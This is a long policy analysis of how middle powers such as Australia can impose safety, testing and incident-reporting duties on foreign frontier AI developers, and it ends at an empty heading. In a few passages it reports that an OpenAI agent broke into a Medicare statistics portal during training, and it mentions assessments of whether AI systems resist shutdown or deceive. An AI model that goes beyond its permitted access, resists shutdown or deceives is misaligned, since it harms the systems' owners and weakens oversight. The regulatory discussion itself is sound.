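# What a middle-power government can require of frontier AI companies

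## Frontier AI, middle powers and the Australian case

Frontier AI regulation is the effort by governments to set rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Only a few companies train such models, and nearly all of them are subject to American or Chinese law. But people in almost every country use the models, and any harm can occur far from the company responsible. A government outside the United States and China that wants to set rules must therefore deal with companies whose head offices, engineers and computers are mostly abroad. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would set up a regulator to do this.

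### What a frontier model is

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Software combines these numbers with an input, such as a question, an image or a file of code, to compute an output. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its safeguards and release. To train the model, the developer starts with random numbers and has computers adjust them using enormous amounts of text and other data until the outputs become useful.

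A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Australian ministers similarly describe frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Both parts of the definition make the law harder to draft. Because the models are general-purpose, a rule about a single use, such as medical diagnosis or credit scoring, covers only part of what they can do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, draws this contrast with conventional, single-task tools. "Highest capability" is also relative to a date. A model that led the field two years ago may be unremarkable today, so a statute has to specify who decides when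 a model enters or leaves the class.

Developers now also run these models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using software tools and websites with little supervision. Unlike a bad answer from an ordinary chatbot, which goes to the person who asked, an agent's actions can affect the computer systems of people who never used it.

### The stages at which a government can act

The developer first runs the training process described above on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and then trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and operate tools. Training determines most of what the model can do and much of how it behaves. A government with authority over the company or the data centre could require a licence beforehand, send inspectors, or order a halt. The Australian case is evidence that a model can do harm during training,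 before any customer uses it. The OpenAI agent that got into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 did so during training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or help to build its successor. Nothing is on sale yet, so a law that takes effect when a product reaches the market does not apply. If AI systems begin to improve themselves with little or no human work, they will do so inside companies first, and the British government has begun to worry about this stage in particular. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released by 10 Downing Street at the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that such development might come soon and that people might not be able to fully understand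 how the systems were improving themselves.

Most customers use frontier models as an online service. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and every request passes through those servers, so the developer can monitor for misuse, tighten safeguards quickly, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Because the service earns the developer revenue in the customers' country, the government there can impose conditions on the developer.

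A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the copies survive even if the developer deletes the original. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that British MPs were told that developers cannot reliably recall some models once they have been widely copied. Checks on an open-weight model can therefore prevent little unless they happen before publication. An order to suspend the model a month later would bind the developer and perhaps a few hosting sites, but everyone else could keep running their copies.

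The last group is deployers, organisations such as banks, hospitals and tax offices that use someone else's model in a product or service. They are usually local, and ordinary domestic law already binds them. They can restrict which files an agent may open or require a person to approve a payment, but they cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. If they use the model through an online service, they also cannot change it much.

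In practice, development and deployment overlap. Developers continue training models after release, and the version that staff use internally may be more capable than the one on sale. The Commons committee concluded that safeguards must apply during development as well as at deployment, and the gaps it lists in British law include controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment. The reasoning is sound because models acquire their capabilities during development, but a state can act on it much more easily if it can send inspectors to the developer's premises.

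### Middle powers

In AI regulation, a middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, a rule-maker or a partner. Its main disadvantage is that it cannot license the place where a model's capabilities are set. It encounters the model later, as a service, a download or a component in a local product, or when an agent enters one of its websites, as happened to Australia. It can attach conditions to business in its own territory and hope that they change what the company does in its home country. It also depends on decisions that others make. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Australian parliamentary committee on AI recorded evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' choices can affect access to advanced models, even when the supplier's country is a close ally.

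Scholars of international relations have disputed the term "middle power" for decades. Some rank states by population, wealth and military strength and apply the term to those below the great powers. Others go by conduct and apply it to states that build coalitions and work through international institutions. Sceptics say it is mostly a label that governments, including Canada's and Australia's, like to give themselves. Defining middle powers by their position towards frontier developers avoids most of this dispute, but it puts Australia in the same class as the European Union, whose market is many times larger, and leaves some countries on the boundary.

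The United Kingdom is the hardest of these countries to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Britain can regulate DeepMind's head office and the researchers who work there, whereas no frontier developer has its headquarters in Australia. So far the British government has made little use of this power. When Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in late November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models. The UK still deals with frontier developers much as a middle power does, though it has more leverage than most.

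France and Canada are difficult to classify. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train their own general-purpose models, but neither company leads the field. Whether their home countries host a *frontier* developer depends on how close to the top a model must be to count. A French authority with the right statute could license Mistral's training runs but not OpenAI's. It makes more sense to classify a country relative to the model in question, so that France is a home state for Mistral's models and a middle power for the American ones.

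A country can also try to improve its position. The Australian government wants AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give its authorities greater "access and influence", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. If a company agreed, Australia would gain some power over a training site, but the company's head office would remain abroad and could decide to train the next model elsewhere.

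### Four kinds of public body

Governments have created many bodies with "AI" in their names, but the names are a poor guide to their powers. A practical way to judge a body's powers is to look at what happens when a developer declines to answer its letter.

A company that refuses a regulator's written request commits an offence or a breach. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set or apply rules, and penalise. Neither Australia nor the UK has one for frontier AI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee has asked for a regulator that could make developers submit their safety claims for outside checking, halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control.

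A safety institute tests and studies models, and its staff may understand them better than anyone else in government, but it usually cannot fine a company or compel it to act, even to answer a letter. The British institute calls itself a research organisation within a government department on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its work depends on voluntary cooperation, as the Society for Computers & Law notes, and this is the main reason the Commons committee wants a separate statutory regulator alongside it.

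A coordinating office works with other parts of government. It brings departments together, settles who drafts what, and briefs ministers, so it would seldom write to a developer to enforce anything. It may greatly influence the content of a law without having any authority over companies.

An existing sector regulator can compel an answer if the question falls within its own statute. One example is Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In late November 2026 parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from content, conduct and platform features. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* gives the maximum penalty as 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. These strong powers apply to online services and what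 happens on them, so they are poorly suited to a model that misbehaves on a developer's own computers during training. Privacy and medicines regulators are similarly limited to their own fields.

### How the Australian plan developed

In November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by the ministers Ayres and Charlton, lists its tasks as evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. A National AI Plan followed in December. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms, with the government adding targeted laws where it saw a need. In March 2026 the government published its expectations for data centres as non-binding guidance,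 according to the chronology in Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*.

The policy changed in July 2026, when the government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on those data-centre expectations (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). It also announced an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The office is a coordinating body in the sense above, which organises the design of the standards and brings together AI work from across government (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The "safety priorities" that ministers listed the same month were the digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026). Nearly all of these concern the use of AI, the last of the stages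 described earlier, and frontier developers were not yet the main focus.

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August. In September, OpenAI told the government about the Medicare portal incident, three months after it happened, and the committee's work became more urgent. On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister a letter of early advice, signed by its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair. The members recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing the national broadcaster ABC, adds that developers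 deploying models and agents in the country would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three other ministers announced that the government would legislate mandatory protections through the AI Standards, and would propose a new regulator to enforce them with the safety institute's technical help. Under the proposal, frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia would have to:

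1. keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage the serious risks that their models pose;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it manages risk;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

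Piper Alderman points out that each item matches a recommendation in the committee's letter. The first is the most ambitious, because "every stage of development" includes training and internal deployment, which for now take place abroad. The government's leverage over those stages comes from the phrase "wish to operate in Australia". This gives it leverage over a company with Australian customers, but it is much less clear whether the phrase would cover a developer that publishes open weights from overseas and sells nothing in the country.

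That day the government also released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. This commits it to less than it may seem, because on several points the reviewers asked only that it *consider* a measure. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation were one such measure. Mandatory incident reporting was another, but the ministers promised it in their own announcement.

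The committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, was out by 24 November, when Dynamic Business covered it in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. For frontier developers, the committee wants active risk monitoring, reporting deadlines, and independent evaluation and auditing, including by embedded evaluators with almost as much access as an employee. It suggests that companies training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes, which is the closest it comes to addressing the problem of position. Much of the rest covers other matters, such as licences for large data centres, payment for Australian writers and artists whose work is used in training, and a standing parliamentary committee on AI.

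### What is law and what is not

As of early December 2026, none of the six requirements is law, and the frontier AI regulator does not exist. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, as Piper Alderman stressed on 2 December. General legislation still applies, and parliament is adding to it with the Digital Duty of Care and with new transparency requirements for automated decision-making that start on 10 December. The transparency requirements will affect organisations that use AI, but they do not oblige a developer to let anyone test a frontier model.

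The timetable appears to have slipped. In October UA.News, again relaying ABC, reported an earlier government aim to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November, according to Information Age, the government expected to give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027. *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, on the Swiss site cash.ch, gave early 2027 as the expected date for the bill.

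The table below draws on Piper Alderman's reading of the November announcement, with the timetable from Information Age.

| Element | What ministers have proposed | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and thresholds | Cover all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia | Whether the test uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), capability, revenue or something else |
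| Independent evaluation | Companies must allow it | How much access evaluators get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
| Risks and incidents | Companies manage "serious risks" and report incidents "rapidly" | What counts as a serious risk or an incident, and the deadline for reporting |
| Penalties | "Significant penalties" for non-compliance | The amounts, whether directors are liable, and whether regulators may use a company's own incident report against it |
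| Start date | A bill in 2027 | When the duties would begin |

The first row matters most to a company trying to work out its obligations, because until the government settles the definition, nobody outside government can say with confidence which developers the other rows would apply to. The open question about incident reports may prove just as contentious. The committee wants limited-use protections, which would stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it had to disclose but leave them free to investigate independently. The ministers did not mention such protections in their November announcement, although they accepted the rapid review's recommendation to explore something similar.

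## What a country can reach when the developer is based abroad

The Australian plan would bind companies that "wish to operate in Australia", which could mean several things. A foreign developer may sell to residents, keep an office there, run or train its models in local data centres, supply the government, or supply local organisations that build its model into their own services. A statute can attach duties to any of these activities, but the choice affects how much a regulator can demand and which developers the law does not cover.

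### The points of contact

A country can impose the widest range of duties on a foreign developer that sells to its residents. It can require the company to publish a safety framework, allow outsiders to test the model and agree to report incidents before selling access, even if the company has no staff or property in its territory. Under the EU AI Act, duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. This approach works less well for training and open-weight release, when the developer may have nothing on sale in the country. The EU Act helps with open-weight release by treating supply free of charge as supply. A law could help with training by attaching its duties to the company instead of the product, so that a developer selling one model in Australia would also owe duties for the next one while still training it. But a developer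 that earns nothing in the country has little to lose by ignoring such a law.

A local subsidiary makes enforcement easier, because the regulator can serve papers on it and a court can seize its assets. But the subsidiary is often a sales office that holds none of the test results or training records the regulator wants, so the statute has to bind the parent company as well. If a developer has no subsidiary, the law can require it to appoint a representative, a person or firm in the country that keeps certain documents, receives notices and answers the regulator's questions. The EU requires this of most non-EU providers of general-purpose models. The regulator can then prove when the company received a demand, but it still depends on the head office for the answer. A developer with no local assets can avoid this oversight by never appointing a representative.

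A country could also regulate data centres. The cloud companies that rent out computing power know who their customers are, so a country could require them to verify identities, keep records and cut off a customer on a regulator's order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules while a model runs, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use at major providers. These do not yet amount to a working system of regulation, and Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari also notes that identity checks are harder at this stage than during training. A training run involves a large customer who books machines for a long period, whereas a model in use receives a constant stream of small requests, many of them from other programs, and inspecting those requests intrudes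 on users' privacy. Requirements on a country's data centres also do not reach developers who serve it from data centres elsewhere, or open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

A government could demand most from a developer that trained its models locally. It could inspect the site, require notice before a large training run, set security standards for the weights and, as the Australian committee proposed, obtain early access for its security agencies. But these duties would apply only to developers that chose to train there. A developer needs land, electricity and planning approval, which gives the government bargaining power, but a company still seeking these can take its project to another country. Leaving is harder once the data centre is running, though a government that adds harsh conditions then may struggle to attract the next one. The developer can also do later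 stages of training elsewhere, including those that shape how the model behaves.

A government can set terms for the AI it buys without a new statute, as any buyer can. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Agencies in New South Wales must use an assessment framework that covers whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. Such terms can cover the workings of a model in detail, but they bind only companies that want the contract. If a developer sells through a local contractor, the contractor makes the promises and must then get the evidence from the developer.

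Deployers are the easiest to reach, and a sector regulator often supervises them already. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is formally guidance, but an institution that ignores it risks its licence. The developer comes under pressure only indirectly, when a bank asks for information that its supervisor wants, and a developer that sells mainly to consumers may face no pressure at all. Existing rules also require reports only of certain events. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model failure, however serious, may not have to be reported if it doesn't cause a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction.

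### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The same working paper, from the AI Governance Taskforce at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, is the most detailed account so far of how governments in this position have used these routes. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. Four are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile) and three in Africa (South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria). The other eight are Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The team left out any jurisdiction whose own developers had trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The UK's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind is based there.

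Five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. They included those that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI, and those that responded to risks specific to such models. From each, they extracted provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They coded whom each provision bound, how firm its wording was, and whether it appeared in binding law, guidance, a strategy or a bill. They also recorded 205 findings of absence, where a completed search found nothing in an area. A language model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text.

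The count covers 101 instruments, with 382 provisions, from twenty jurisdictions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Australia has 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but all its binding ones are in laws for particular sectors. The UK's twelve binding provisions are in its Online Safety Act and its Crime and Policing Act, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

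These counts measure legal form, which is a rough guide to what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so Japan's total of zero binding provisions makes its regime look weaker than it is. The four areas also come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The study leaves out defence and national security.

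The results on evaluation matter most for a country that wants frontier models tested. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and 90 provide for organisations to assess themselves. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The abstract seems closer to the truth, because Article 30 is mainly about government support for testing and certification, and it requires operators of "high-impact" AI only to make an effort to obtain certification in advance.

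Middle powers in the study place duties on developers and public authorities as well as deployers, and the mix varies by type of provision. In evaluation, 43 provisions fall on deployers, 40 on providers and 30 on national authorities. In risk assessment, 46 per cent fall on public authorities and only three provisions fall on deployers. Schwab and colleagues write that duties attach to "deployers, purchasers, platforms, and supervised firms". Some public body already had authority over each of these groups before general-purpose AI existed.

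### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the main exception, and the only jurisdiction in the sample apart from the EU that has legislated binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Its AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an Enforcement Decree that fills in the details. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it covers an American developer even without a Korean office. Most of its duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning both companies that develop AI and those that offer products built with it.

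The duties aimed at frontier models apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, are state of the art, and pose risks that meet a severity test. The operator of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for managing them, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Separately, operators must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output, and further rules cover high-impact uses in fields such as health care.

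The Act is less specific about what operators should look for. According to Schwab and colleagues, its risk provisions cover critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but do not name weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. It also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision they found in Korea is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice for operators above the compute threshold, which might address some of these omissions.

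A foreign operator with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it is above a certain size. The Decree's size tests include annual revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service sales of 10 billion won, and an average of one million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the results of the operator's safety work to the ministry, and if the representative breaks the law, the Act treats the breach as the operator's own. The size tests suit a company like OpenAI, which has revenue and countable users. A laboratory that publishes open weights from abroad could exceed the compute threshold and still be too small to need a representative, which would leave the ministry without a contact in Korea.

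A company can be fined up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) for failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that neglects its risk assessment can therefore be fined only if it also disobeys an order to fix the problem. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the first could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. The Act is in force, but nobody yet knows how a frontier developer would respond to a Korean order it disliked. The fine alone would hardly persuade it to comply, but it might do so to stay on good terms with the government of a valuable market.

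### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that middle powers should give up on laws that try to shape how frontier models are built. He wrote the essay for AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In his view, they try to use middle powers to influence the United States and China, and this no longer works.

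His main example is the EU AI Act, which he describes as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and slow to adapt to new technology. He thinks the worst of this doesn't apply to its provisions on general-purpose AI, and he calls the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice an effective tool. But he expects trouble when a provision starts to burden a developer, because the developer can then ask the American government to put pressure on the EU. That leaves transparency requirements. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and he doubts that the EU's requirements add enough to justify the effort.

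Leicht also expects things to get worse, writing that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over". In his account, the EU's data protection law succeeded abroad because mid-level officials negotiated it before politicians and the public were paying much attention, and companies had built their systems around it by the time opposition formed. AI has no such quiet period, because the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies, and European governments have to fear retaliation in other areas. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

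The argument that such rules are counterproductive has two parts. Americans who favour safety rules now have to answer the accusation that they are importing European ideas. In the middle powers, campaigners who ask a government to use its limited influence with Washington on a global cause lose credibility on questions where they could help. Leicht wants these campaigners to work on defences against AI misuse, the economic effects of income moving from local workers to American AI companies, and national AI strategy in general. He and Dean Ball have since developed the positive side of this argument in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which holds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

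Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers have already done what Leicht recommends, since most of their legislation concerns how people use AI. If so, his criticism applies only to the EU, South Korea, some unpassed bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, and now the Australian plan. This does not show that those few laws are worth having. Schwab and colleagues also argue that governments could do more without waiting for a treaty. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds, and changing the others' mandates would be a domestic matter. That is true of the drafting, but the matter would stop being domestic once a regulator used the new power against an American company, which is what Leicht is worried about.

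The Medicare incident is a harder case for Leicht. OpenAI's agent got into the portal during training, so no rule about deployment in Australia would have applied to it. Leicht could answer that the portal should have been better defended, and his own programme includes such work. But defence also depends on information, and Australia learned of the incident from OpenAI three months late. SB 53 does little to fix this, because reports under it go to Californian officials. A national duty to notify the affected country's government would add something that American state law does not. It would require little of developers, so it seems less likely to provoke a fight with Washington than, say, a power to halt training, which is the kind of rule Leicht's argument is strongest against.

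### Whether a company can comply for one country only

Leicht says that developers cannot feasibly build wholly separate AI products for separate markets, so a condition on entering an important market is in effect a rule about development. Others dispute that separate products are infeasible. If they are right, a company can satisfy a middle power with paperwork alone.

Lawyers discuss this as part of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU standards. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the phrase loosely, and separates laws that expressly apply abroad, as the Korean Act does, from standards that companies adopt for other reasons. The spread of such standards depends on more than market size. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists other conditions, including rules stricter than those elsewhere, a regulator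 competent enough to write and enforce them, and a product that the company cannot cheaply split into a compliant version for one place and an ordinary version for everywhere else.

In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph argues that AI compliance is mostly divisible, meaning that a company can comply differently in each country. Data protection law forced companies to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and after that it made no sense to run a weaker system in parallel. With AI, the model is the expensive part, and it can stay the same everywhere while the risk assessments and disclosures vary, so a company can give Brussels more documentation than it gives another government. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with Iradukunda's view that the exception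 already applies. On this view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs too much, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide.

Much of the disagreement disappears when one takes the duties separately.

| Duty | Can a developer meet it for one country only? |
|---|---|
| File documents with the national regulator | Yes, for the cost of some staff time |
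| Report incidents to the national regulator | Yes, although the developer must first have a way of detecting them |
| Block certain requests or features | Usually, with filters on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights |
| Let independent experts test the model | It can limit access to one country's experts, but any flaw they find is in the model everyone uses |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by training, testing and serving a separate version |
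| Protect the weights from theft | No, because a thief can take the same weights from any site that holds them |
| Control internal deployment | No, because it happens inside the company and not in any one market |

Christoph is right about the top of the table, and Iradukunda is right about the bottom. Divisibility does not make the requirements in the upper rows less useful to a middle-power regulator. Australia, for example, wants incident reports about Australian systems and loses nothing if Canada receives none. Divisibility becomes a problem when the aim is to make the model safer, because a company can comply on paper in one country without reducing the risk.

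The duties in the bottom rows pose a different difficulty. If a duty would change the model for every customer in the world, the developer will weigh the cost of that change against its earnings in the one country that demands it. Earnings in the EU may be large enough to justify the change, but when a smaller market acts alone, the developer can comply more cheaply by releasing the model everywhere else. A smaller country can avoid this by asking for model-level measures that the EU already requires and limiting its own separate demands to duties that a company can meet locally.

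## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Once a country knows which foreign companies it can reach, it has to decide which of them its frontier rules cover. Australian ministers have so far spoken only of models at the cutting edge and, as Piper Alderman notes, have set no thresholds. Legislators elsewhere define coverage by training compute, company revenue, model capabilities, the number of local users, an official's decision, or some mixture of these. California passed its law in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it, lists the choice of companies among the decisions the state still faces.

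### Training compute

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model then counts as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must meet the Act's strictest duties. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The California total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the first long training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

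Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation have generally been able to do more, including more that is dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test, and outsiders can in principle check the result.

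In a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate a model's training compute. The first starts from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, the total is about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The second starts from the model. Training a model of the usual design takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Austrian regulator RTR gives about the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* in the German magazine digital-magazin.

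Outsiders can do this calculation for Llama because Meta published both numbers. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published theirs, and there are few public estimates that a regulator could defend in court. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on third-party estimates just to decide which countries host a frontier developer. A regulator in Canberra would therefore depend on the developer's own declaration, and the records needed to confirm it would be in another country. The statute can at least require the developer to show its calculation, and presume that a model is above the threshold if the developer refuses.

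Even an accurate count of training operations can understate a model's capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which may leave the small model with a low total of its own. Extra training after the main run is less of a problem, because California counts it and the EU test uses the "cumulative" amount.

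Neither law counts the computation used to run the finished model. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of software flaw in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check whether each attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, a user who makes twenty of them has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The model's training compute is unchanged, but a customer who can pay for twenty attempts has a much more capable tool. Giving a model more time to reason before it answers can have a similar effect. A law with a compute threshold therefore needs another way to cover models that fall below it.

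### Company revenue

According to The Paypers, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers, which it defines as companies with more than US$500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same amount, measured over the preceding calendar year, and most of its duties apply only to companies that also meet the compute test.

Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. California State Assembly committee analyses show that legislators first added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

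A revenue test is the easiest to check because a regulator can apply it from audited accounts. But it misses a laboratory that uses investors' money to train a leading model before it has much to sell. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it also misses a company whose sales have only just risen sharply. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that critics also worry that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company just over the line must meet the full set of duties, far more than one just under it, which gives a growing company a reason to stay under.

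A middle power must also choose between worldwide and local revenue. Worldwide revenue is a better guide to what the company can afford. Local revenue shows how much business the company could lose in the country, but the company can reduce the figure by booking its sales through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2025* (2025), an exposure draft for rules against scams, gives Australian drafters a precedent because it defines "Australian revenue" and an "active Australian user test".

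### Local users

A count of local users measures how many people a model could affect directly. In the EU, the Commission considers this count, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate a model. Under the criteria reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

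Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a slight political or cultural bias matters little in one conversation but may shift opinion across millions of them, even if the model is well behind the frontier. They also write that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A test based on how widely a model is used therefore suits a government worried about chatbots' influence on public debate better than one worried about weapons or loss of control.

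Only the companies that serve a model can count its users accurately. Röttger and colleagues reject download figures and press coverage as substitutes, and they reject surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. They propose that every provider with more than a set number of users report the monthly users of each model, and that the authority add up the reports. The total would still be too low where businesses build a model into their own apps, since one business account can serve a million people. It would be zero for a model that is still in training, as in the Medicare incident.

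### Measured capability and designation

Testing what a model can do measures risk more directly than any of these figures. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. To apply it, a regulator needs access to the model, skilled testers and a set of tests whose results it can defend if they are disputed.

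Capability tests go out of date. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmarks cannot yet give companies legal certainty on their own, because models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace the old ones, and there is no standard method. The submission supports using compute for now, with a capability test as an alternative. A developer that wants a low score can also test its model without tools or with little time to reason. Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so a capability test cannot trigger duties at the start of training.

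Designation allows a minister or regulator to name a model or company as covered after weighing the evidence. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of criteria such as the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and tools. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Designation is therefore the best available way to cover a model whose capability comes from computation after training. Australian law already uses designation for scams. According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) to the scams draft, a minister may designate the businesses or services that the scams framework will cover.

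Designation works badly if the official acts late, or gives in when a powerful company or its home government objects. A foreign developer may also complain that the country has singled it out. Because the regulator needs evidence about a model before it has authority over the developer, the statute should let the regulator demand information from any company that might qualify for designation.

### Four companies and three tests

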